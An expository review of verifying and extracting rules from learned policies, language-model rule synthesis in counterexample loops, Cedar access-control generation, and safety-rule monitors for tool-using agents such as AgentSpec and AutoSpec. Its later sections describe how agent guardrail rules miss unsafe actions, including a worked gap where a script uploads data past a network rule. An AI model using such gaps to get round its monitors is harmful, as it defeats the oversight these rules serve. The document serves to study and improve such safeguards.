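The ten rules described the network's habits but could not play the level. Seven of them have "jump" as their action, which is usually the best one, but Mario also has to move right to finish. Coppens and colleagues therefore collected the moments when the rules and the network gave different actions, and used them to split the rules responsible. The refined list scored about as well as the network over 50 games. It was also harder to read, with seven conditions in one rule.

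A smaller experiment in the same work shows that extracted rules can omit part of what a network has learned. An agent crosses a 20 by 20 grid to reach the top right corner. It loses 1 point per step, or 10 for stepping into one of a few muddy cells. The network had learned to walk around the mud, but the first extraction produced two rules that leave this out: go right until the last column, then go up. Refinement produced seven rules that include the detour.

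### Why high fidelity can miss every unsafe action

An extracted rule describes what the network usually does, so it can miss the rare actions that a safety rule must forbid. The cells beside the mud were a tiny part of the grid, so leaving them out hardly affected the summary's accuracy. If two rules are wrong in four of 400 cells, their fidelity over the grid is 99%, even if all four errors lead into the mud.

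A network can also take unsafe actions that its description leaves out. For example, rule 4 might describe a payments network that actually follows rule 3. If 50 of the network's 10,000 actions are unsafe and the description is wrong about only those 50, the description still has 99.5% fidelity.

Let f be the fidelity and u the share of the network's actions that are unsafe. In the worst case, all the disagreements between the description and the network fall on unsafe actions, so the description is certain to reproduce only a share 1 − (1 − f)/u of the unsafe actions, or none if this is negative.

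| Share of actions that are unsafe | Share certain to appear in the description at 99% fidelity | Fidelity needed to be certain of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 99.99% |

The disagreements may fall elsewhere. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured where they fell for simulated drones that share a grid and exchange messages. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 tests and a fidelity of 97.9%. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells. But at that fidelity each drone has about four disagreements in a full episode of 200 steps, so it has one near another drone every three or four episodes.

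Farooq and Iqbal also prove a bound that connects fidelity to safety. The network's collision probability is at most the tree's probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. Their verifier calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, so the bound is

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

The bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the probability, as they acknowledge. To keep the bound below their limit of 1%, the trees would need a fidelity of about 99.9965%. They therefore ran the networks through 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. This is good evidence about the networks, but it comes from the simulation and didn't require the trees.

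The figure for the trees is not strictly proven either, because it depends on estimates of how the other drones behave. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from these estimates at 1.68 percentage points and state that the total would remain under the 1% limit. This can't be right, because the error alone exceeds the limit.

Fidelity also predicts performance poorly. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks left and leaves by a side exit just before the end, which earns the full reward. If the corridor is 99 steps long in each direction, a student that always walks left agrees with the teacher on 99 of its 100 decisions, but misses the exit and earns nothing. One that always walks right agrees on only one decision in 100, but earns almost the full reward at the other end.

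*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) found the same pattern in Atari games. A simple model with 82.9% fidelity played Ms. Pac-Man badly, while a tree with 54.7% fidelity played Road Runner better than the network it came from.

A perfectly faithful description of a network would still not be a safety rule. An exact copy of the email network would accept "25.net", just as the original does. A network also picks one action where several may be safe, so "the agent goes right here" doesn't mean that going up is forbidden. Coppens and colleagues partly allow for this by treating actions as interchangeable when the network's reward estimates for them are nearly equal, but such actions may not be equally safe. To decide whether the described behaviour is acceptable, an auditor needs a target that doesn't come from the network.

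### Letting the extracted program act

The best reply to these objections is that the extracted program can replace the network. Safety then no longer depends on how closely the program matches the network, and a verifier can check a tree much more easily than a network.

Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a network trained to play a simplified Pong, in which the player must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, but an SMT solver found a losing case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. The original network did not lose from that position, so extraction had introduced the error. They found the part of the tree responsible and added one test at the top that chooses a safer action. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired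 tree never loses. They point out that the network could have losing cases of its own that nobody can rule out.

The proof required equations for the ball and paddle. Bastani and colleagues had no such equations for Atari Pong, so they could only check how far the measurements could change before the tree's action changed. The check took under three seconds per state. For a comparable network, a specialised verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Their cart-pole proof covers only the first ten steps, under a simplified model of the motion.

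Replacing a network with a tree can also reduce performance, and recent results vary widely. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compared trees with their teacher networks on eight control tasks, with tree size capped at 1,024. The trees nearly matched the networks on most tasks and scored higher on one version of a lunar landing task (233 against 149). On the half-cheetah task, the average reward fell 44%, from 8,898 to 5,023. VIPER had lost only 4% there, but with a tree of nearly 10,000 nodes and a much weaker teacher.

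*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distils a teacher policy for controlling a power grid into a tree with 199 nodes. The tree agreed with the teacher in 78.3% of test states, while a random forest with 190,628 nodes agreed in only 63.3%, so a bigger model is not always more faithful.

Better algorithms can make the trees smaller. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) explains that a small tree can waste its few tests copying details of a complicated teacher. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) tested trees with 3 to 31 decision nodes. Given enough nodes, trees built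 step by step, without having to fill every level, came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees did.

Decision trees are still the usual choice. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers papers up to 2024, lists 17 works that imitate a trained agent with a decision tree, five that use a program and two that use rules. One obstacle to using programs is the computation needed to search for them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* that the best earlier methods needed tens of millions of program runs.

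### Do programs cope better with new situations?

A program that replaces a network may face conditions it has not met before. Verma and colleagues tested both kinds of driver on four new tracks, and the programs finished all four while the networks crashed on all four. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar claim for programs that steer a robot around a grid.

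Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and attributed much of the difference to the experimental set-up. They suspected that the racing programs coped with sharper bends because they drove more slowly. When they halved the reward for speed, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track, and of these, 76% also completed one new track and 69% the other. Only four of 15 networks learned to complete the harder training track, but all four also completed both new tracks. Networks that drive cautiously can therefore transfer to new tracks too, although most training runs did not produce a network that could complete its training track.

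In the grid tasks, the original networks had either received the whole grid as input or used a more complex design with memory. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the cells around the robot and its last action. After training on small grids, this network earned the full reward on grids of 100 by 100 cells in four of five tasks. Trivedi and colleagues' programs had done so in two.

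Neither the programs nor the networks did well on a third task, which was to leave a tight parking space. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of 15 networks did, but the networks had a slightly higher average success rate (18% versus 16%).

Programs had a clear advantage in a maze with few walls, where the agent has to remember which cells it has visited. A search guided by a language model found a standard path-finding algorithm that solved mazes of every size tested. The networks averaged about a tenth of the full reward even on the small mazes. However, the program came from a single run of the search, and the algorithm assumes the agent can jump between distant cells.

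## Experiments with language models that write rules for a verifier

A language model can also act as the proposer. It reads the requirements in plain language, writes a rule, receives a counterexample and tries again. This suits readable rules because the engineer doesn't have to design a sketch first and the model can use the vocabulary of the requirements. Even so, *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) notes that CEGIS has rarely been used with language models.

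Löding and colleagues' guaranteed limit on the number of counterexamples no longer applies when a language model writes the rules, because the model receives earlier counterexamples only as text in its prompt and may contradict them. Suppose the payments agent's rule 3 has just failed on the unconfirmed request for 900. The model might write "permit if the payee is known and the amount is not over 100". This rule blocks the request for 900, but it also blocks the confirmed payment of 40 to the plumber, which was an earlier counterexample. If the model then goes back to rule 3, the loop can alternate between the two rules forever.

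A short program can restore the guarantee by testing each candidate on all the stored counterexamples and sending only those that pass to the verifier. Löding and colleagues' limit then applies again, but there is still no limit on how many attempts the model needs before a candidate passes.

### Regular expressions and an exact checker

The cleanest test of a language model in this role uses regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings. If a stands for "approve", p stands for "pay", and the star means "repeat any number of times", then (ap)* describes traces in which every payment directly follows its own approval. Stars can be nested, so ((ap)*c)* describes a series of sessions that each end with a closing event c. A program can decide whether any two regular expressions describe the same strings and, if not, produce a string on which they differ. The verifier's answer is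 therefore exact, as in the ideal form of the loop.

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, gave a model a few labelled strings and asked it for the hidden expression. Their loop works like this:

1. The model writes an expression and a short explanation of it.
2. A program checks that the expression is valid and labels all the stored examples correctly. If it doesn't, the model gets the errors and tries again, up to three times. This is the repair step.
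3. The verifier compares the best attempt with the hidden expression. If they are equivalent, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise the verifier returns up to 250 counterexamples. They include strings that the candidate wrongly rejects and strings that it wrongly accepts, as applicable.
5. The model reads its last explanation next to the new counterexamples, states what went wrong and starts again. This is the reflection step. After 12 rounds the run counts as a failure.

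The repair step is the consistency filter described above, except that after three failed tries the program passes on the best attempt, even if it contradicts an old counterexample. Liu and colleagues added the step because they had seen models return expressions that didn't fit the examples in the prompt.

They also grouped the counterexamples. If a candidate is wrong about S2#run, S8#run and every similar string, the verifier returns the single pattern S[0-9]#run, so the model receives the whole family of errors instead of one example.

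In the comparison condition, the model received up to 3,000 randomly chosen labelled strings. The loop could collect about as many, so the comparison mainly tests the choice of examples rather than their number. Most experiments used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The "simple" expressions use three letters, and the "extended" ones add operators such as "and" and "not".

| Hidden expression | Random examples | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, repair and reflection |
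|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no nesting of stars | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Simple, stars nested three deep | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, stars nested four deep | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, no nesting of stars | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Extended, stars nested two deep | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

Counterexamples account for most of the gain on the hardest tasks of each type. On the simple expressions, they raised the number of successful runs from 2 to 15 out of 63, and repair and reflection added another 9. Grouping strings also helped the full loop, which solved 85.7% of the tasks on simple expressions with stars nested two deep, compared with 47.6% with single strings. The evidence for reflection is weaker, since success on the hardest extended tasks was higher without it (88.9% against 77.8%), although each figure comes from only about 20 runs.

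The choice of model mattered more than any of these techniques. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 85.7% of the simple tasks with stars nested four deep, while gpt-oss-120b solved 38.1%.

Angluin's L*, an older method, would have done better still. The hidden expressions correspond to automata with three to nine states, and L* is guaranteed to find such an automaton after at most eight wrong proposals if it can also query whether particular strings belong to the language. The experiment therefore shows how well language models use counterexamples, not that they are the best proposers for this problem. Language models should have an advantage on tasks where part of the target is described only in words.

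Errors in a model's reasoning can also be useful feedback, alongside counterexamples. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model guess loop invariants for C programs. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true each time a program repeats a loop, much like the inductive invariants that Zhu and colleagues used for controllers. When the verifier rejects a guess, the model writes a step-by-step argument for why the guess should hold. A language model translates each step into logic, and an automatic check finds the first faulty step. The method solved 445 of 460 programs. A mistake in the translation can lead to misleading feedback, but it can't cause a wrong invariant to be accepted, because the verifier still checks the invariant itself.

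### AutoCedar: fixing the target before writing the rules

Both of these experiments started with a formal target, but a firm usually has only a document. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such a document into a formal target and then has a model write rules to meet it. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source access-control language from Amazon Web Services. Each rule permits or forbids an action by a certain kind of user on a certain kind of resource. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. A compiler turns Cedar rule sets into formulas for an SMT solver, which can compare two rule sets over all possible requests.

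The running example is a web app where a musician shares a new album. The document allows band members and the producer to download any track, but an embargo on a track blocks everyone from downloading it. Fans may stream a track only after its release. The app should deny every other request.

**The schema.** AutoCedar first has a model propose the vocabulary, one small declaration at a time, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. The reviewer can be a person or a second language model. This step matters because every later check uses only this vocabulary. If the schema gives each user a role such as "band member", the rule will let members of any band download the album, and no later check can detect the error. In the test run, the model instead linked each track to its album, each album to its band and each band to its members. The condition for band members was then

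resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)

where "principal" is the user who makes the request.

The model then works out which requests each sentence restricts. "The producer may also download any track" could mean that the producer doesn't need to be a band member, or that band members can download only if they also produced the album. The wording favours the first reading. The embargo sentence restricts both band members and the producer. For each sentence, the model writes one short Cedar condition, which Vatsa and colleagues call an atom. The solver rejects atoms that permit nothing or everything, and the reviewer compares the rest with their source sentences.

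**Floors and ceilings.** From the approved atoms, a fixed procedure calculates the target. A floor is a set of requests that the final rule set must permit. A ceiling is the outer limit of what it may permit. If F is the floor, C the ceiling and P the set of requests that the rule set permits, the target is

F ⊆ P ⊆ C

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Action | Floors: requests the rule set must permit | Ceiling |
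|---|---|---|
| Download a track | A member of this album's band, if the track is not under embargo; the producer, if the track is not under embargo | Nothing beyond these two |
| Stream a track | A fan, if the track is released | Nothing beyond this |

The floors and ceilings coincide here because the document requires all other requests to be denied. If a document doesn't specify whether its list is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer for an answer. If the list is incomplete, the rule set may allow or deny requests between the floor and the ceiling.

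The model writes the actual rule set only at this stage. In the test run, its first attempt passed all the checks. To demonstrate a failure, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand. The solver returned a counterexample in which the producer, who is not in the band, downloads a track under embargo. AutoCedar sent the model this counterexample with an instruction to tighten its rules because they were more permissive than the ceiling. When a rule set blocks something inside a floor, the instruction is to loosen the rules. This happened in a run on the requirements for a conference paper management system. The first candidate stopped reviewers from reading their own submitted reviews, and the second passed all 79 checks.

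AutoCedar never changes the target during this stage. It keeps a history of the candidates and tells the model when they start to repeat, but it doesn't force new candidates to fit old counterexamples. If 20 attempts fail, it stops and returns nothing. Any rule set it returns has a proof over all requests that the target covers.

The album example also shows what such a proof can miss. The approved condition for the producer was simply

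principal.isProducer

which is true of anyone marked as a producer, including the producer of somebody else's album. This is the same mistake that the schema avoided for band members, and the rule set passed every check with it. Vatsa and colleagues use the case to show how a later correction works: the reviewer objects, AutoCedar adds a link from each album to its producer, and only that one sentence needs a new atom. But somebody has to notice the problem first. The target also covers only actions that the document mentions. If the schema contained an action for deleting tracks and the model wrote a stray rule that permitted it, no check would fail.

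### Correct rules for the wrong target

Vatsa and colleagues first tested the loop alone, on a benchmark of 221 tasks called CedarBench. Each task supplies the schema and the target. Seventy-nine tasks are variations on official Cedar examples, and the team wrote the other 142 by hand to cover cases such as delegation, time limits and emergency access. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both solved all 221, averaging 1.67 and 2.51 attempts per task respectively, for less than five cents each.

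They then varied the feedback on 100 of the tasks, using GPT-5.5:

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| The target as well, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| The verifier's own output, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
| AutoCedar's repair messages, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 |

Showing the model the target did not increase the number of tasks it solved, but its failures came much closer to passing. Repeated attempts with the verifier closed most of the remaining gap. With the repair messages, the model solved the last six tasks. These messages combine the instruction to tighten or loosen the rule with warnings about repeated candidates, so the test doesn't show which helped.

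It is harder to test whether the rule sets do what people wanted, so the team built 200 cases with known answers. They started from structured specifications in 43 application areas, compiled each into a reference rule set, and had a language model rewrite the specification as ordinary prose. AutoCedar received the prose and the schema but not the reference. Its rule set permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases. The same model, GPT-6-Luna, matched the reference in 132 cases when it wrote the rules directly.

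AutoCedar failed to finish in three of the other 22 cases. In the remaining 19 it returned a wrong rule set that satisfied its target, so the target was wrong each time. In 16 cases a floor included requests that the reference denies, in two a ceiling excluded requests that the reference permits, and one case had both faults. An error in a floor is more dangerous because every rule set that meets the target must then permit something it should block. Seventeen of the 19 targets forced a false negative of this kind.

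A better proposer could not have avoided these errors. When AutoCedar calculates the target itself, the proposer has little to do. Vatsa and colleagues point out that the floors are valid Cedar rules and that joining them gives a rule set that always passes. The improvement from 132 to 178 therefore probably comes more from splitting the requirements into small conditions and reviewing each one than from the counterexamples. The loop is needed for targets from elsewhere, such as those in CedarBench, where the floors alone may not be enough.

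A second test used 316 requests from three sets of real requirements, for course registration, conference management and health records. This time AutoCedar also had to write the schema. It could express 270 of the requests and decided 268 of them correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. Of AutoCedar's 48 failures, 46 were requests that its schema could not express, which Vatsa and colleagues attribute partly to unclear sentences in the source documents.

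These results may slightly overstate how well the method works. The prose in the 200 cases came from structured specifications, so it is more explicit than most real documents. The experiments also don't evaluate AutoCedar with a human reviewer. People might catch the misplaced producer condition more often than a model does, or they might tire after reviewing many atoms and approve the rest without reading them.

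### How accurately models translate plain language

In those 19 cases, the translation from ordinary language into a formal target failed. Published accuracy figures for this step vary widely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck and reports figures among the lowest, with only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into planning definitions correct. A planning definition states a starting situation and a goal in a formal language called PDDL, so that a planning program can search for the steps between them.

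The two figures are scores from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), one for GPT-4o without special training and one for Gemma 2 27B after training on the task. The test used three simple worlds, in which a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's definitions, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the problem in the text. A planner would therefore have produced plans for nearly all of them, but most of those plans would have solved a different problem from the one in the text.

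Many of these errors arose because the models declared types of objects, as PDDL authors often do, although the definitions in the prompt for two of the worlds used none. Zuo and colleagues found that scores rose considerably when they ignored such declarations. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that half of the benchmark's floor-tile problems, 3,086 in all, contradict their reference answers. In their sample of 300 problems from all three worlds, 58 were faulty, so a perfect translator could score at most 80.7%. These faults explain only part of the low scores, but they are another reason not to treat the 2024 range as a measure of current models.

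Newer models do much better on some tasks. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo and Chrpa (2026) had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six were correct more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The task was easier in that the models had to translate only the goal, not the starting situation. Balyo and Chrpa had also refined the prompt for this task over several rounds.

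Results for temporal logic are equally mixed. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tests six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five formulas per requirement from each model. Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand and concluded that general models are becoming viable assistants for partly automated translation, even without special training. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) introduces a specialised translator whose formulas were well formed in 93.7% of cases and equivalent to the reference in 27.8%. The general models in that comparison scored at most 15.4% on equivalence, but they were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

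Part of the difficulty is linking each phrase to the correct predicate of the system, such as one that refers to the right shelf. *GinSign* (2025) separates this skill from getting the logical structure right, which includes placing "before" and "unless" correctly. An earlier translator, Lang2LTL, got the structure right every time in three test settings. When the predicates also had to be right, its accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for a warehouse.

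High accuracy per sentence may not be enough for a whole document. If a model translates each condition correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of translating all the conditions correctly in a document with 20 of them. This is a strong argument for reviewing conditions one at a time, as AutoCedar does.

A solver reports an error if a formal text doesn't run, but it doesn't detect a wrong meaning in a text that runs. Letting the model check its own translation can make the translation worse. Vaccarino and colleagues asked models to review such translations without a reference answer, and the resulting rewrites broke 11.8% of the translations that had been correct. Their system replaces the model's review with fixed checks, for example whether the formal text declares as many objects as the original mentions. It accepts a rewrite only if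 the number of detected errors goes down, among other conditions. With this system, rewrites broke 1.3% of the correct translations, and average accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher than without repair.

The acceptance test also prevents endless cycles. Each accepted rewrite lowers the number of detected errors by at least one, so a translation that starts with five can go through at most five accepted rewrites. A translation with no detected errors may still contain errors that the fixed checks don't detect.

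### From an agent's instructions to Cedar rules

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) applies the approach to tool-using agents. Its pipeline turns an agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the organisation's written policy into Cedar rules that check each tool call. A program derives the schema from the tool descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the rules and gets feedback from two critics. A set of Cedar tools looks for syntax errors, conflicts between rules and rules that have no effect, and another language model judges whether the rules match the text.

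Unlike AutoCedar, this loop has no target that formally defines a correct decision. The Cedar tools can show that a rule set is badly formed or conflicts with itself, but without such a target they can't produce a request that the rule set decides wrongly. The loop relies on the second model alone to assess what the policy means, and that model has no reference answer either.

The test used recorded runs of agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written a policy of 88 rules for these agents with the help of GPT-5.2, and had programmed checks for 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their pipeline covers substantially more of the policy, but do not count how many of the 88 rules that includes. In ordinary runs with the handwritten checks in place, no violations of those 23 rules remained, but the Cedar rules still blocked something in 167 of 300 runs.

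They interpret these blocks as violations of the rest of the policy, but no labels show which blocks were right, and the breakdown gives reason to doubt this interpretation. Across the three versions of the ordinary tasks, 259 runs tried to write to a medical record, and the Cedar rules blocked 253 of them. A single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked all 259. The two rules that blocked most often, 416 times each, both require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any write. If the user had no chance to confirm in the recorded tasks, these rules would block every write regardless of its content.

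The published rules are short and carry comments, so a reader can find problems that the automatic critics let through. One rule forbids an order for a medical service if it states any priority other than "stat", meaning immediate. Another forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. A routine order therefore passes both rules only if the agent leaves the priority out. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the first rule from the code of the earlier handwritten checks, not from the written policy, to make the comparison fair. An urgent order can satisfy both rules, so a search for rules that can never be satisfied together would miss the problem, but a floor that contained routine orders would catch it.

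Four of the policy's eight sections, on matters such as how the agent presents itself and explains its clinical reasoning, have no Cedar rules because checking them would require judging what text means. Cedar also has no memory of earlier steps, so separate code reads the trace and sets flags, such as "the user has confirmed this write", for the Cedar rules to test. To detect urgency, this code searches the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "hurry". If it only looks for the words, "there's no rush" would count as a request for urgent treatment, and an auditor who read only the Cedar rules would not see why.

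## Experiments with safety rules for tool-using language agents

Mondl and colleagues had no labels showing which blocks by their rules were correct. *AutoSpec* uses such labels to edit rules that an expert has already written.

### Expert rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced the language of these expert rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a list of predicates that must all be true, and a response. One example covers money transfers:

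```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the user must confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. Each predicate is a short Python function whose code doesn't appear in the rule.

Wang and colleagues first wrote rules by hand from two benchmarks' descriptions of their risks. In SafeAgentBench, a simulated household robot is told to do things like pour water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with the rules it completed none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In RedCode-Exec, an agent is told to write and run risky programs. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, and reviewers judged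 58 of the flagged programs harmless. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent had not produced the requested flaw.

OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the risky cases. These rules stopped 87.3% of the remaining risky programs. For the robot, 95.6% of the alarms were correct, but the rules caught only 71.0% of the hazards. The paper also gives 95.6% as the share of hazards stopped, which contradicts the 71.0% figure. Some rules were too narrow and others too broad. A rule about sensitive files covered only the files in its examples, and a rule about spills banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

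Expert rules can also do badly on new traces. *AutoSpec* tested the household expert rules on 100 newly recorded traces from SafeAgentBench, using its own labels. The rules caught only 17 of the 52 unsafe traces.

### How AutoSpec edits a rule

AutoSpec needs the expert rules, the labelled traces and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain. It treats a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events. Each round has four steps:

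1. Run the current rules on all the labelled traces and collect the false positives and false negatives.
2. Find predicates that separate the missed unsafe traces from the wrongly blocked safe ones.
3. Turn these predicates into candidate edits.
4. Score every candidate on all the labelled traces. Accept the best one if it beats the current rules, and otherwise stop.

Step 2 uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and known facts. The facts have the form "predicate p is true of event i in trace t". AutoSpec passes them to the solver ILASP, with the missed unsafe traces as positive examples and the wrongly blocked safe traces as negative ones. The solver looks for the shortest combination of predicates that is true of at least one event in every positive example and of no event in any negative one. The combination can contain several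 alternatives, each a group of predicates that must all be true of the same event.

The solver's answer only suggests which predicates to use. Four operators do the editing:

| Edit | Before | After | Error it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | block if A | block if A ∧ p | false positive |
| Add an exception | block if A | block if A ∧ ¬p | false positive |
| Remove a condition | block if A ∧ p | block if A | false negative |
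| Add a branch | block if A | block if A ∨ B | false negative |

An edit that fixes a false negative often creates false positives, so AutoSpec also tries chains of several edits.

AutoSpec ranks candidate rule sets mainly by F1 score, which is 2c / (2c + FP + FN), where c is the number of unsafe traces caught, FP is the number of safe traces blocked, and FN is the number of unsafe traces missed. F1 is 1 for a perfect rule set and 0 for one that catches no unsafe traces. AutoSpec breaks ties by higher precision (the share of blocked traces that are unsafe), then by fewer unresolved counterexamples, and then by fewer rules.

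This acceptance test is looser than the one in standard CEGIS, where a new candidate must handle every earlier counterexample. AutoSpec can accept an edit that brings back an old error as long as the overall score improves. The loop always stops because the number of rounds is limited and it accepts only improvements. But because it never accepts an edit that lowers the score, even temporarily, it can miss a better rule set that takes several edits to reach.

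### The network-call example

*AutoSpec* illustrates the loop with an agent that runs scripts. Ten of its traces are unsafe and 15 are safe. The first rule blocks every network call:

block if net_call

In the first round, AutoSpec finds nine safe scripts that the rule blocks because they use a package manager, a tool for downloading software. The predicate "pkg_mgr" picks them out, so AutoSpec adds an exception:

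block if net_call ∧ ¬pkg_mgr

This raises precision to 0.75. The rule still misses one unsafe script, so it must be blocking nine unsafe scripts and three safe ones.

The missed script steals credentials. It reaches the network through another program, so "net_call" is false. The solver finds that "reads credentials" and "contacts an external host" are both true of this trace and of none of the wrongly blocked ones. AutoSpec adds them as a branch:

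block if (net_call ∧ ¬pkg_mgr) ∨ (rd_cred ∧ ext_host)

The rule now catches all ten unsafe scripts, and the loop stops. The three false positives must remain, because adding a branch never reduces what a rule blocks.

F1 also has a weakness as a target, because it gives a missed theft and a false alarm the same weight, which few firms would do. Adding the branch gives an F1 of 20/23, or about 0.87. Suppose another edit removed the three false positives but let a second unsafe script through. Its F1 would be 16/18, or about 0.89, so AutoSpec would choose it and leave the credential theft unblocked.

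The new branch has a further problem. *AutoSpec* notes that its two predicates hold at different steps of the missed trace, but by its own definition a rule fires only if all the predicates in a branch hold on one event. The branch would therefore miss an agent that reads the credentials in one call and sends them in the next. A temporal rule would catch it:

□(ext_host → ¬◆rd_cred)

*AutoSpec* leaves temporal operators to later work, although a programmer can put some history inside a predicate.

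Someone who reads the finished rule can find a gap that the scores don't show. For example, a single script might install a package and then upload the firm's customer list. The rule lets it run because "net_call" and "pkg_mgr" are both true of it and it reads no credentials. If no labelled trace contains such a script, the gap doesn't affect the rule's F1.

### What the reported scores measure

The main experiment used 291 labelled traces, 191 from programming and 100 from the household robot. The 91 unsafe programming traces came from RedCode-Exec, and GPT-5.1-Codex generated the 100 safe ones.

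| Method | Programming: FP / FN | Programming: F1 | Household: FP / FN | Household: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules, unedited | 31 / 1 | 0.698 | 0 / 35 | 0.493 |
| Language model as judge, with ten labelled examples | 0 / 12 | 0.813 | 9 / 4 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0 / 26 | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 |
| Random edits | 32 / 1 | 0.692 | 0 / 35 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec | 2 / 0 | 0.980 | 4 / 3 | 0.933 |

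*AutoSpec* describes these as results on held-out traces, which were not used for the edits, but the counts contradict this. In the household domain, AutoSpec missed three unsafe traces and caught 94.2%, which implies a total of 52. The whole household dataset has 52 unsafe traces, so the test must have included all of them. The F1 of 0.933 is also the same as AutoSpec's score on the traces it learned from.

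In the programming results, AutoSpec's row implies 48 unsafe traces and every other row implies 38, so the methods were not compared on the same traces. The 0.980 score again equals the score on the training traces.

A separate experiment randomly assigned 70% of the traces to learning and tested the finished rules on the other 30%. F1 on the new traces was 0.957 for programming and 0.842 for the household robot. These figures are more trustworthy than scores on the learning traces, which are inflated because AutoSpec picks each edit for how well it fits those traces.

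The household test set had only about 30 traces. Its reported precision of 0.800 and recall of 0.889 most likely mean that the rules caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and blocked 4 of 12 safe ones, or a third of the robot's harmless tasks. With only 18 unsafe traces, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. The language model judge had scored 0.881 in this domain after seeing only ten examples, so AutoSpec's lead over it may disappear on new household traces. In programming, AutoSpec's 0.957 is still well above the judge's 0.813.

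Even the programming figure probably overstates performance a little. The prompts for the safe traces asked for harmless operations that avoid triggering the security predicates, whereas legitimate work often involves deleting files or calling a server. The split was also random, and the 91 unsafe traces come from 25 risk categories, with up to four from each, so most test traces closely resembled some of the learning traces. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) instead derived 15 readable rules from 461 failures on 282 coding tasks and tested them on 100 other tasks. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The agent received these rules only as advice, which may partly explain why so many abnormal runs remained.

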